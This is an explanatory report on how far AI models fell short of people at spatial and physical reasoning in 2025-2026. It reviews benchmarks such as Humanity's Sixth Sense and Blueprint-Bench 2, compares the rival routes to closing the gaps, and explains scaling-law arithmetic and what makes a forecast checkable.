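# Competing forecasts for closing the remaining spatial and physical reasoning gaps in AI

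## What the spatial and physical gaps are, and the rival routes to closing them

AI systems that prove theorems and write large programs still misread everyday scenes and mishandle everyday objects. Researchers and companies disagree about what will close these gaps in spatial and physical reasoning.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, showed OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a photograph of a bookshelf and asked whether two more law-review volumes, about as thick as the white ones already there, would fit before the separator. The model answered no, because there was too little room beside the last book. In fact they would fit, because the books were leaning with gaps between them, and pushing them upright and to the left would free plenty of space. The model's answer was based only on the books' current positions, whereas a person would also consider how they could be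 moved.

The other failure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with a head camera and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task in five scenes, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. One task was to move a single dish from a table to the dishwasher rack, and the dish ended up in the rack in five of 90 scored attempts. Most of the same models played a full melody on a toy piano in most of their attempts, and all of them walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt.

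Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they are oriented, what fits, and how a scene looks from another viewpoint. GPT-6 Astra made a spatial error in Guo and colleagues' test when asked whether a diver in a photograph could see a fish behind her. Physical reasoning means working out how objects support, push, carry or break one another, and what will happen next. GPT-6 Astra also made a physical error, describing the taut chains between a team of horses and a plough as slack and concluding that they were bearing no load. That error began with a misread shape, and the two kinds of reasoning often overlap in practice. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts movement as part of spatial intelligence and divides tasks into static ones, about a fixed scene, and dynamic ones, which require imagining a change.

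Models seem to struggle partly with inferring a 3D scene from a 2D image. In *CueClash* (2026), frontier models' answers about 3D relations tended to follow the image's 2D layout, most clearly on questions about fit. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of medium-difficulty items correctly when the layout pointed to the right answer and 61% when it was misleading. The gap shrank to 4 to 6 percentage points when the frontier models worked from coordinates or a top-down map.

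AI has several spatial reasoning gaps, and they change over time. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about twenty interior photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has matched the human score on this clearly spatial task. A forecast that "the spatial gap" will close by some year therefore needs to specify which gap.

### Answering, predicting and acting

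A system can answer a question about a scene, predict how the scene will change, or act to change it. Forecasts often treat progress on one of these abilities as progress on all three, but the evidence gives little support for that.

One gap is in predicting the effects of a change. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must fetch an envelope from under a book with a cup on top. Even if the robot can list the three objects and their positions, it still has to foresee that sliding the book will take the cup along, and so move the cup first. In the benchmark, a model is given photographs of a real room and a written description of a change, then answers questions about the resulting room, which it is never shown. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the 21 models tested, scored about 22 points lower on questions about the room after a change to one object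 than on questions about the room as photographed. Its score recovered when the change was a rotation of the whole layout. The difficulty, at least for that generation of models, was in tracking how one local change affects everything around it.

Producing a convincing picture of the future is a different skill again. A world model is a model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given an action, and many current ones do this by generating video from a starting image. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave 11 of them pairs of nearly identical images whose true futures differ: a box resting a few millimetres short of its tipping point at a table edge, say, and the same box a few millimetres past it. A model solved a pair only if both of its videos ended correctly. Guessing would solve a quarter of the pairs, and the best model averaged less than that. (A model that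 draws the same ending for both images scores zero, which is how a system can do worse than a coin.)

On the same images, a vision-language model answering in words changed its answer mainly where the actual outcome changed. A coding agent that measured the image came even closer to the true boundary, and when Luo and colleagues fed its measurements into a physics engine, only 4 of 761 predictions changed. The images contained the necessary information, and the physics was easy, but the video models failed to read the one quantity that determined the outcome. However, these scenes each had a single sharp threshold, which a sink full of dishes rarely has.

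Acting adds further demands. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) concludes that vision-language models "understand what to do, not how to move". Models that had to output the gripper's 3D position directly failed in most episodes. They did far better when they passed a short instruction to a specialised robot model, especially if they also marked the target point on the camera image. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), nine models directed a body to find a target and sit on it. The best model succeeded in about one in six episodes. Every model's success rate dropped between finding the target and reaching it, and again between reaching it and making contact.

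In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models that are better at answering questions are also better at controlling robots. They turned 24 models into robot policies, the programs or networks that convert what a robot senses into actions. Starting from a pretrained model, already trained on broad general data, worked better than starting from scratch. But a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot, and extra training on skills such as pointing or judging depth did not reliably improve control. Most of the models were small, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and all the trials ran in simulation.

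Evidence from the largest models suggests the opposite. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's new skill at 3D modelling led people to try it on robots, and that it briefly beat purpose-built systems to the top of one robot-control benchmark. The link between answering and acting may be weak in small models and stronger in very large ones. One model is weak evidence for that, so forecasters who rely on the link should argue for it.

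### Four routes and a fifth view

Supporters of general multimodal scaling expect models trained on text together with images, video or sound to pick up spatial and physical skill as they grow. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to both reason well and output good movements.

The robot-data camp thinks recordings of physical work are what models lack. Many of these recordings are gathered by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely. Further training on them turns a multimodal model into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs robot movements. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations.

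Advocates of simulators and synthetic 3D data want robots to practise in simulated worlds, from physics engines to the generated driving and robotics scenes that *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) describes. A failed attempt there has almost no consequences, but the approach has to overcome the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

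Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found the Paris company AMI, argues for new architectures that learn to predict the world. His favoured design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of missing or future input instead of its pixels, so it can ignore details like fluttering leaves and keep what the task needs.

A fifth group thinks touch, hardware and reliability will determine how quickly the gaps close, whichever of these routes succeeds. They can point to trials reported by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, controlling a robot arm, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Huxiu attributed the failures to weak control of fine contact and force. This evidence is quickly becoming outdated, because *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*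 (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, reports a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success on precision tasks in three months.

Many laboratories combine these routes. A VLA, for example, already combines a general model with robot data. Huxiu describes a researcher who gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot and received a working simulation of the scene. Williams expects roboticists to use the model this way, whether or not it ever controls their robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats data, simulation, world models and hardware as parts of one loop of perceiving, modelling and acting.

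The dispute is over which ingredient limits progress. An ingredient is limiting if improving it, with the others held fixed, makes the whole system noticeably better. For example, if a robot still drops plates after training on ten times more data, but stops dropping them when fitted with a better fingertip, data was not the limit for that task.

### What more data buys

Arguments about limits often lean on a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its data, size or computing power. A basic version for data is:

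L(D) = E + A·D^(−α)

Here L(D) is the model's error on examples it did not train on, and D is the amount of training data. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. A is the removable error at one unit of data, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly that error falls as D grows.

An invented example shows how strongly the benefit of more data depends on α. Suppose D is measured in thousands of hours of robot recordings, with E = 0.05 and A = 0.40. At one thousand hours, the error is 0.45 for any α. Ten times as much data multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−α), which is 0.79 when α is 0.1 and 0.50 when α is 0.3.

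| Hours of recordings | Error if α = 0.1 | Error if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first halving of the removable error takes a tenfold increase with the larger exponent and a thousandfold increase with the smaller one. For a company that pays people to steer robots, that difference could make an expensive plan impossible.

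No amount of data can reduce the error below the floor. If E were 0.20 in this example, even the favourable exponent would leave an error of 0.25 after a million hours. A floor can come from information missing from the recordings. For example, video of a hand pressing a puzzle piece into place does not record how hard the hand pressed, however much of it is collected.

A laboratory may not be able to tell from early results which situation it is in. Suppose the error falls from 0.45 to 0.37 as the data grows tenfold. Both the slow curve in the table (α = 0.1, E = 0.05) and a fast curve with a high floor (α = 0.3, E = 0.285, A = 0.165) fit those two points. At a million hours, the slow curve has reached 0.25 and is still falling, while the fast curve has nearly flattened at 0.31. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every measurement so far and still expect quite different results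 from spending another billion dollars.

Much of the disagreement between the camps is about the values of α, D and E. Advocates of robot data think α is reasonably good and D has been too small. Simulation could supply an enormous D, but the simulator's errors may set a floor that more data can't lower. Proponents of new architectures hope to get a better α or a lower E from the same data, and those who emphasize touch suspect that E is high for anything learned from cameras alone. General scaling relies partly on data from outside robotics, which this one-variable formula cannot show.

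The formula also does not directly predict whether a robot will complete its task. For a robot policy, L is typically the mismatch between predicted and recorded movements, and even a small mismatch at the wrong moment can make the robot break a glass it is handling.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast has a date, a measurable outcome and a threshold that separates success from failure. Ideally it also has a probability.

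Playground's article of 23 November 2026 contains a fairly good example of a testable forecast. The company calculates that, if progress continues at its rate since September, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks in a prominent real-robot benchmark by November 2027, with each task taking minutes and costing roughly $12. The forecast's weakness is that it is conditional. If the best system completes only half the tasks, Playground can reply that the pace did not hold, which is a real possibility because the projection rests on about three months of unusually fast progress. Playground could have avoided this problem by giving an unconditional probability.

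Probabilities also let a reader compare forecasters who were all wrong. One common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. A single result provides little evidence of either forecaster's skill, but a series of results provides more.

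The outcome also needs conditions attached. "Loads a dishwasher" could mean one dish in a simulator or a family's dinner plates in a real kitchen, with or without a person standing by to help. The time allowed matters too. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. Another condition is the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do.

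Most of the best-known statements, whichever camp they come from, are too vague to test as forecasts. Fei-Fei Li, co-founder of the 3D-generation company World Labs, has called spatial intelligence "the next frontier of AI", which gives a direction but no threshold. LeCun's position, in Chatellier's account, is that designing world models is the main obstacle to progress "over the coming decades", a period too long to provide a useful test. Zeyu Shen, a sceptic and doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything" in robotics, which only complete dominance of the field would contradict. Such remarks can still contain good arguments about mechanism that deserve an answer, but they cannot count as successful forecasts if events happen to match them.

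## How large the gaps were in late 2026

Scores from 2025 are a poor guide to how large the gaps are now, because the best results on some tests have more than doubled since. They still show which abilities models lacked almost entirely in 2025 and which were only weak.

### The position in 2025

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, answered the question in their title with "Not yet". The team, from Apple, built SPACE, a set of fifteen tests adapted from research on people and animals. In some of them the model watched a video tour of a simulated environment, then had to point towards landmarks, pick out the right map, or find a shortcut that the tour had not used. (Psychologists have used shortcuts since the 1940s to judge whether a rat carries a map in its head.)

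Each multiple-choice question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. After a first-person tour, GPT-4o chose the right map 33% of the time, compared with 97% for people, and the right direction to a landmark 32% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero at finding shortcuts. In the perspective-taking test, the model had to imagine standing beside one object and facing a second, then say where a third would be. GPT-4o scored 27% and people scored 80%.

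Ramakrishnan and colleagues also gave the models most of the tests as text, with each layout drawn in rows of characters. GPT-4o's perspective-taking score rose to 56%, and its score on combining two grids of coloured dots by a simple rule rose from 41% to 94%. Some of the text versions were easier than the pictures, but the text versions of these two tests closely matched the pictures. Much of the deficit therefore seems to have come from trouble reading the layout from the image, which fits what *CueClash* later found with coordinates and top-down maps.

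That split between text and images persisted in models released after 2024. Stanford AI Lab reports that GPT-5.2 identified an object's orientation correctly 97.9% of the time from text and 14.3% of the time from images. GPT-5.4 reached 99% on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a text-only test that takes place in a two-dimensional grid world, and Snorkel AI has since archived the test. Most of the progress left to forecast in spatial reasoning is therefore not in reasoning from written layouts, where models have already made most of their gains.

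In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Cai, Wang and colleagues at SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University tested it on about 24,000 questions from eight spatial benchmarks. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) sorts the questions into six abilities. GPT-5 reached human level on two of them, metric measurement (such as estimating the size of a room) and spatial relations (how the objects in view lie relative to one another). Human level is probably a low bar for metric measurement, since few people can judge a room's area well by eye.

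GPT-5 remained well behind people on the other four categories. In mental reconstruction, which means working out an object's full shape from a few views, it solved some problems that every earlier model had failed. It was still weak at perspective-taking and at deformation and assembly, which covers knots, folded boxes and parts that fit together. The last category, comprehensive reasoning, combines several abilities over many steps, as in finding a route through a large building. Cai and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often had a sound plan for a problem but failed because it lacked a reliable picture of the shapes involved.

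### Gaps that closed or nearly closed

Blueprint-Bench 2, the floor-plan test, is the clearest case of a closed gap. When Andon Labs released it in May 2026, the best model was GPT-5.5, which now scores 0.362 on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect plans score 1. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, equal to the human score. The next highest scores were 0.544 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.512 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.497 for GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs' trend line through the leading models rises by 0.04 a month.

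The tie's meaning depends on the scoring. Half of the score measures whether the right rooms connect to one another. Most of the rest depends on how many doors each room has, how densely the rooms connect overall, and how many rooms and doors there are, and 5% depends on orientation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the calculation is deterministic and involves no AI judge, which makes it hard to dispute. The agents have to show the rooms' relative sizes, but none of the six components measures size, so a plan with every door in the right place could score very well even if its proportions were wrong.

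The human score is also less reliable than its three decimal places suggest, because it comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. It is far below a perfect score, so the people also made many mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon has matched a modest human performance at working out which room leads to which. This is a real achievement, but it falls far short of an architect's understanding of the apartment.

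Epoch AI runs its own test of whether models can find mistakes in assembled furniture. The best model in November 2025 identified the mistake 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% by September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The model has to understand a three-dimensional object from one photograph, compare it with the instructions, and find an error such as a bracket that faces the wrong way. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* reports that the test uses 60 photographs of deliberately misassembled IKEA furniture. With so few items, chance could move a score by about ten points either way, but the improvement is much larger.

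DoNews reports that GPT-6 Astra, the fastest model in the test, took a median of about three minutes per item. That is fast enough to check a finished shelf but too slow to guide someone through assembling one. Neither account gives a human score, so the 80% result is evidence of rapid progress but can't be used to measure the remaining gap.

Some companies' models have also become much better at solving mazes. In SPACE, GPT-4o completed 10% of the mazes it saw as images. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) built MazeBench, a separate set of 110 maze images ranging from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 squares, and GPT-5.5 solved 92% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only about 30%, and Claude models from the previous generation solved 2% to 6%. The size of a gap can therefore differ greatly between laboratories, which matters when interpreting forecasts about what "AI" will be able to do.

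Progress on these tasks has been rapid, and in each one the model has most of the evidence in front of it and as much time as it needs to study it. A maze is flat and fully visible, the misassembled shelf comes with a manual, and the apartment comes with photographs of its rooms.

### Gaps that stayed open

Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test that includes the bookshelf question, gives models much less information to work with. Guo and colleagues wrote 522 questions about things people infer at a glance from 288 images and 234 video clips. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every point on a written marking guide. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and people scored 93.1%. Later in October, Scale Labs, which hosts the ranking, listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. The margins of error are about four points, so the two models are effectively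 tied.

Some of the test's questions are social rather than spatial or physical, such as one about why a man stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra did worst on these.

| Part of the test | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time and causation | 58.2% | 97.0% |
| Physical and spatial logic | 53.6% | 94.9% |
| Social understanding | 46.1% | 89.1% |
| Abstract and contextual inference | 55.6% | 89.2% |
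| All images | 55.6% | 94.1% |
| All videos | 51.1% | 91.9% |

On the physical and spatial logic questions alone, the gap is 41 points, slightly wider than on the whole test, which also includes social questions. Within that category, GPT-6 Astra did worst on reachability, or whether someone or something could get to a given place, scoring 22% compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. Each subcategory has only a few dozen questions or so, but a difference that large suggests that GPT-6 Astra has a particular weakness that other models have partly overcome.

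*Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, includes a photograph of a striped flag on a pole against an open sky and the question of which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is towards the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered right to left on all three of their attempts, giving a direction within the flat picture rather than out of it.

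Another question shows a 1920s aircraft engine on a museum stand, with a cage around its shaft, and asks whether the cage spins when the shaft does. It does not, because it is bolted to the engine casing. The same three models answered, again on every attempt, that the cage would turn with the shaft. To answer correctly, a model has to see what the cage is attached to, not just what it is near. A robot that made this mistake while repairing a machine could put its hand in the wrong place.

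Three companies' models gave the same wrong answers, and the pattern is general. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause. On questions that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Models misread something visible, such as size or facing direction, in 53% of all failures, and failed to infer something hidden or implied in 41%. They reasoned incorrectly from correct observations in only 5%. On questions about whether an action is feasible, 62% of the failures were errors about size and fit.

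Guo and colleagues conclude that current ways of scaling models have done little for this kind of intuition, but their results also allow a more hopeful reading. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%. Whatever caused them, gains of about 15 points between neighbouring versions suggest that the ability has not stalled.

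*Flat-Pack Bench* appears to show an even wider gap, but its scores are old. The benchmark (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, has 602 multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture. Some are about the order in which parts were joined or whether two parts end up connected. The largest group requires following a part from one moment to another, even when a hand or another part temporarily hides it. People scored 94%, the open model InternVL3-78B 41% and GPT-5 38%.

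Both of those models date from 2025, and the leading score on Epoch AI's furniture test nearly tripled in the ten months to September 2026. The best current models would therefore probably score above 41% on Flat-Pack Bench. How far above is uncertain, because Epoch's test involves comparing a photograph with a manual, while Flat-Pack Bench requires keeping track of a part such as a table leg while someone turns the table over.

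### Why the scores differ so much

The answer format has a large effect on the measured gap. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) posed the same 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes in two formats. With four options to choose from, GPT-5-mini scored 54% and people 88%. When both had to answer in their own words, GPT-5-mini scored 41% and people 65%. The model trailed people by 33 points in the first format and 24 in the second.

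A simple correction explains part of this. If someone who does not know an answer picks an option at random, the share of questions they really know is roughly:

adjusted score = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for a 25% chance of guessing right lowers GPT-5-mini's score from 54% to 39%, which is enough to account for its whole drop. The same correction lowers the human score only from 88% to 83%, leaving 18 points of its drop to 65% unexplained. Perhaps people gave descriptions that the answer key did not allow for, or the open questions had more than one reasonable answer. Cai and colleagues make this kind of correction when they compare benchmarks, but many published scores lack it.

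Video is usually harder for models than still images. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, 23 of 25 models did worse on video, and the average drop was 7 points. Some of that drop can depend on how many frames of each clip the tester gives the model. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 18 points higher on the video questions with up to 500 frames per clip than with 10.

More time and tools can improve a model's score as much as switching to a new model. Guo and colleagues reran 388 of their questions inside coding harnesses, where a model could crop, enlarge and re-examine the image. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31% to 51%, but it typically took 72 steps to reach an answer. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59%. Closer inspection helped models notice cues they had missed. But models still mistook things that overlap in the image for things that are lined up in space, because enlarging a flat picture does not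 add depth to it. They made 102 such errors without the tools and 101 with them.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle worlds whose rules the player has to discover, provides an extreme example of what a harness can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, at a cost of $19,000. This result shows what a model can do with plenty of money and time, but the score after one quick look is more informative for tasks like a robot putting down a plate.

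The human baseline varies too. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept only the 522 that passed three rounds of review, with every reviewer agreeing on the answer. Twenty people then took the test and scored 93.1%. Removing questions that people disagree about is bound to raise the human score, so this figure should be read as performance on questions with an obvious answer. The gap may still be real, because removing ambiguous questions ought to help models as well, and people were right 86% of the time even on questions where they said they were unsure.

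Elorian develops visual models and Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, so both benefit if customers believe that current models perform poorly on visual tasks. The scores in their tests still look sound. AI judges from three rival companies ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 6.6% without the images, so the wording of the questions alone does not explain its normal score. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which abilities a company chooses to test.

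Academics face a milder version of the same pressure. A new benchmark on which models already match people attracts little attention, and an old one tends to disappear once models master it, as SnorkelSpatial did. The benchmarks in use at any moment therefore tend to test what models cannot yet do. They are good evidence that particular gaps exist, but they don't reliably show how often an ordinary user would run into one.

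### The scores side by side

The rows below run roughly from the oldest models to the newest. Scores are not comparable across rows. A dash means there is no human score to compare with the model's.

| Task | Date | Best model | Model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE: choosing the right map after a first-person tour | 2025 | GPT-4o | 33% | 97% |
| SPACE: perspective-taking from images | 2025 | GPT-4V | 28% | 80% |
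| Flat-Pack Bench: following furniture assembly on video | 2026, with 2025 models | InternVL3-78B | 41% | 94% |
| SPATIALAB: multiple choice | 2026, with 2025 models | InternVL3.5-72B | 55% | 88% |
| SPATIALAB: open answers | 2026, with 2025 models | GPT-5-mini | 41% | 65% |
| MazeBench: solving mazes from images | 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 92% | – |
| Epoch AI's test: finding furniture-assembly errors | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 80% | – |
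| Humanity's Sixth Sense: all questions | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 55.4% | 93.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense: physical and spatial logic | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 94.9% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2: floor plans from photographs | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 | 0.586 |

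## The case for scaling general multimodal models

Supporters of general scaling think laboratories can teach their main multimodal models spatial skills, such as judging what fits on a shelf, by continuing to improve them with more computing power, more images and video, and more practice at difficult tasks. They see no need for a separate programme to teach these skills.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that proponents of scaling have. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares it with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, rose from 83.3% to 95.9%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding particular controls in screenshots of professional software, it rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. The largest gain was in transcribing printed string quartets, where a note's pitch depends on its exact height on the staff. That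 score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. OpenAI sells Astra as a general model, and these otherwise very different tasks all require reading layout carefully.

However, OpenAI also gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from general ability and how much from practice at drawing parts and clicking buttons.

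### How an image becomes tokens

A language model represents fragments of text, called tokens, as lists of numbers. *SSR* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to add images. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for text.

Typically, the software first shrinks the photograph to 448 by 448 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 32 rows of 32 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across patches, so that each list describes its patch in context. Many systems then merge the patches in groups of four, so the language model receives 256 tokens, each covering a square 28 pixels wide.

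Geometric detail can disappear at several points. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 448 turns a five-pixel gap beside a book into about half a pixel. Many models now take large images in tiles, which keeps more detail but uses more tokens. Many encoders learned by matching pictures to captions. A caption may mention books on a shelf but hardly ever the angle at which the third one leans, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve that angle. Zhang and colleagues make a different complaint, that the patches are flat, with no 3D structure built in.

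*Sophon* (2026) shows that a model may do well on ordinary spatial questions while using little geometry. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.8% on the spatial part of BLINK, an established benchmark. But when asked 200 times which way a cloud of coloured points had turned, it answered "counterclockwise" every time. GPT-4o gave the size of the turn as 45 degrees in 98% of cases. Untrained people found the task easy. In photographs of kitchens and desks, a model can use its knowledge of what usually sits on what, but it can't do this with coloured points.

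The failure may lie in the language model rather than the encoder. In the models that *Sophon* traced, the difference between right and wrong answers emerged in the late layers after further training on the task. One would expect this if the image tokens had carried the information all along and the language model hadn't learned to use it, though this isn't proof.

A camera also discards depth before any software is involved. The height of an object in the image is

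h = f·H / Z

where H is its real height, Z its distance, and f the camera's focal length in pixels. A one-metre cupboard two metres away and a two-metre cupboard four metres away look equally tall. A model can often guess which it is seeing from the usual size of cupboards, and a larger model knows the usual size of more things.

More video could help because a second viewpoint supplies what a single picture lacks. If the camera moves sideways by a distance b, a stationary object shifts in the image by

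d = f·b / Z

With f = 1,000 pixels and a movement of 10 centimetres, an object two metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 10 centimetres farther away shifts by 47.6. A model can use this 2.4-pixel difference to tell which object is in front. After the shrinking described above, the difference is only about a quarter of a pixel, so extra video is of limited use to a model whose encoder discards fine detail. This is one reason to expect larger encoders and more video to work better together than either alone.

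A model can get around the encoder by writing programs that crop the original photograph, count pixels and calculate, as the coding agent in *The Flip Test* did. Astra may not always need a program. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved a small picture of a playing card as a text file of about 45,000 colour values, without giving its width or height. Astra read the file and correctly guessed the jack of spades. It guessed right again when they changed the width from 100 pixels to a less obvious 94. This was an informal test with one famous card, but it suggests that a strong language model can reconstruct a two-dimensional layout from raw numbers, and that the encoder doesn't strictly limit what the whole system can see.

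### What larger models have gained

If general scaling works, bigger models from the same family should do better on spatial tests. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxisBench* using SpinBench, a benchmark of 2,599 questions about moving, turning and viewing objects. They tested 37 models and compared sizes from 1 to 38 billion parameters within four open families. The table shows their results for one family, InternVL3, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

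| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 38 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying which of two objects is on the left | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Spotting the odd car out across viewpoints | −0.10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Saying whether an object moved left or right | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Working out left and right from the side of a scene | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Picking the view after a stated rotation | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

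Scores change with model size quite differently from row to row, which makes extrapolation risky. Recognising a car from a new angle was nearly solved at 8 billion parameters, although results from the smallest models alone would have made it look hopeless. Mental rotation, the last row, stayed at chance up to 14 billion parameters and then reached 0.19. That could be the start of a similar jump or a small deviation from a flat trend. GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, scored slightly below chance on mental rotation.

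These models had trouble with some perspective questions even when they didn't need to read the image. In one version, the prompt stated which object was nearer, so a model could answer from the text alone. GPT-4.1 had a perfect score when the imagined viewer stood behind the scene, which only swaps front and back, but it scored 0.09 when the viewer stood to the side. Models have since become much better at working from written layouts, so general progress seems to have fixed much of this weakness.

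Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MultihopSpatial*, object that enlarging the language part of a model does little to improve spatial reasoning. They wrote 4,500 questions that combine up to three conditions, such as finding the farthest rectangular object in front of a seated person, and required models to name the answer and draw a box around it. Qwen3-VL's share of correct answers rose only from 37.8% with 4 billion parameters to 41.3% with 235 billion. InternVL-3.5 was the exception, as the share of questions on which it both answered and located the target correctly rose from 5.2% with 8 billion parameters to 27.4% with 38 billion. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger version's vision encoder, which has 6 billion parameters instead of 300 million.

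The paper's own results make that explanation doubtful. Both figures come from a mode in which the models reason in writing before they answer. When the models answered immediately, the 38-billion-parameter version scored 9.7%, slightly worse than the 4-billion version's 10.3%. The 38-billion version used the same large encoder in both modes, so the encoder cannot be the whole cause. A better encoder may help only when the model reasons before answering. The language model also grew between the two versions, so separating the two effects would require swapping encoders while keeping the language model the same.

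Lee and colleagues' results for proprietary models are more favorable to general scaling. GPT-5.2 answered 19.3% of the questions correctly when it responded immediately and 57.9% after reasoning. The first score is worse than guessing, probably because the model kept answering from the camera's viewpoint when the question specified someone else's. Written reasoning helped much less as the problems got harder. On questions asked from another person's viewpoint, it added an average of 11.9 points when there was one condition and 4.9 when there were three.

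### Eight million spatial examples

A laboratory can also train its model on more spatial data without changing the architecture. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this approach to build the SenseNova-SI models. They collected about 4 million existing examples and generated 4.5 million more questions, mainly from detailed 3D scans of rooms. They emphasized perspective-taking in the new questions because existing datasets had so little of it. They then trained several open models further on the full set. Each run took about three days on 128 processors, which is little computing for a large AI company.

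The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 gained the most. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 61.5, compared with 58.8 for GPT-5 and 63.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Results differed widely between individual benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube: imagining a scene from a few views | 41.5 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| VSI-Bench: the layout of rooms seen on video | 42.1 | 68.8 | 79.2 |
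| MMSI-Bench: expert-written questions about several images | 28.0 | 43.3 | 97.2 |
| EmbSpatial: relations from a robot's point of view | 76.3 | 72.0 | 90.3 |

The MindCube result deserves less weight than its size suggests, because Cai and colleagues trained on other questions from the same benchmark, and their model still scored 52.5 without the images, well above the 33 expected from guessing. The gain on MMSI-Bench is more informative because experts wrote each question by hand, but the model still scored far below people on that benchmark.

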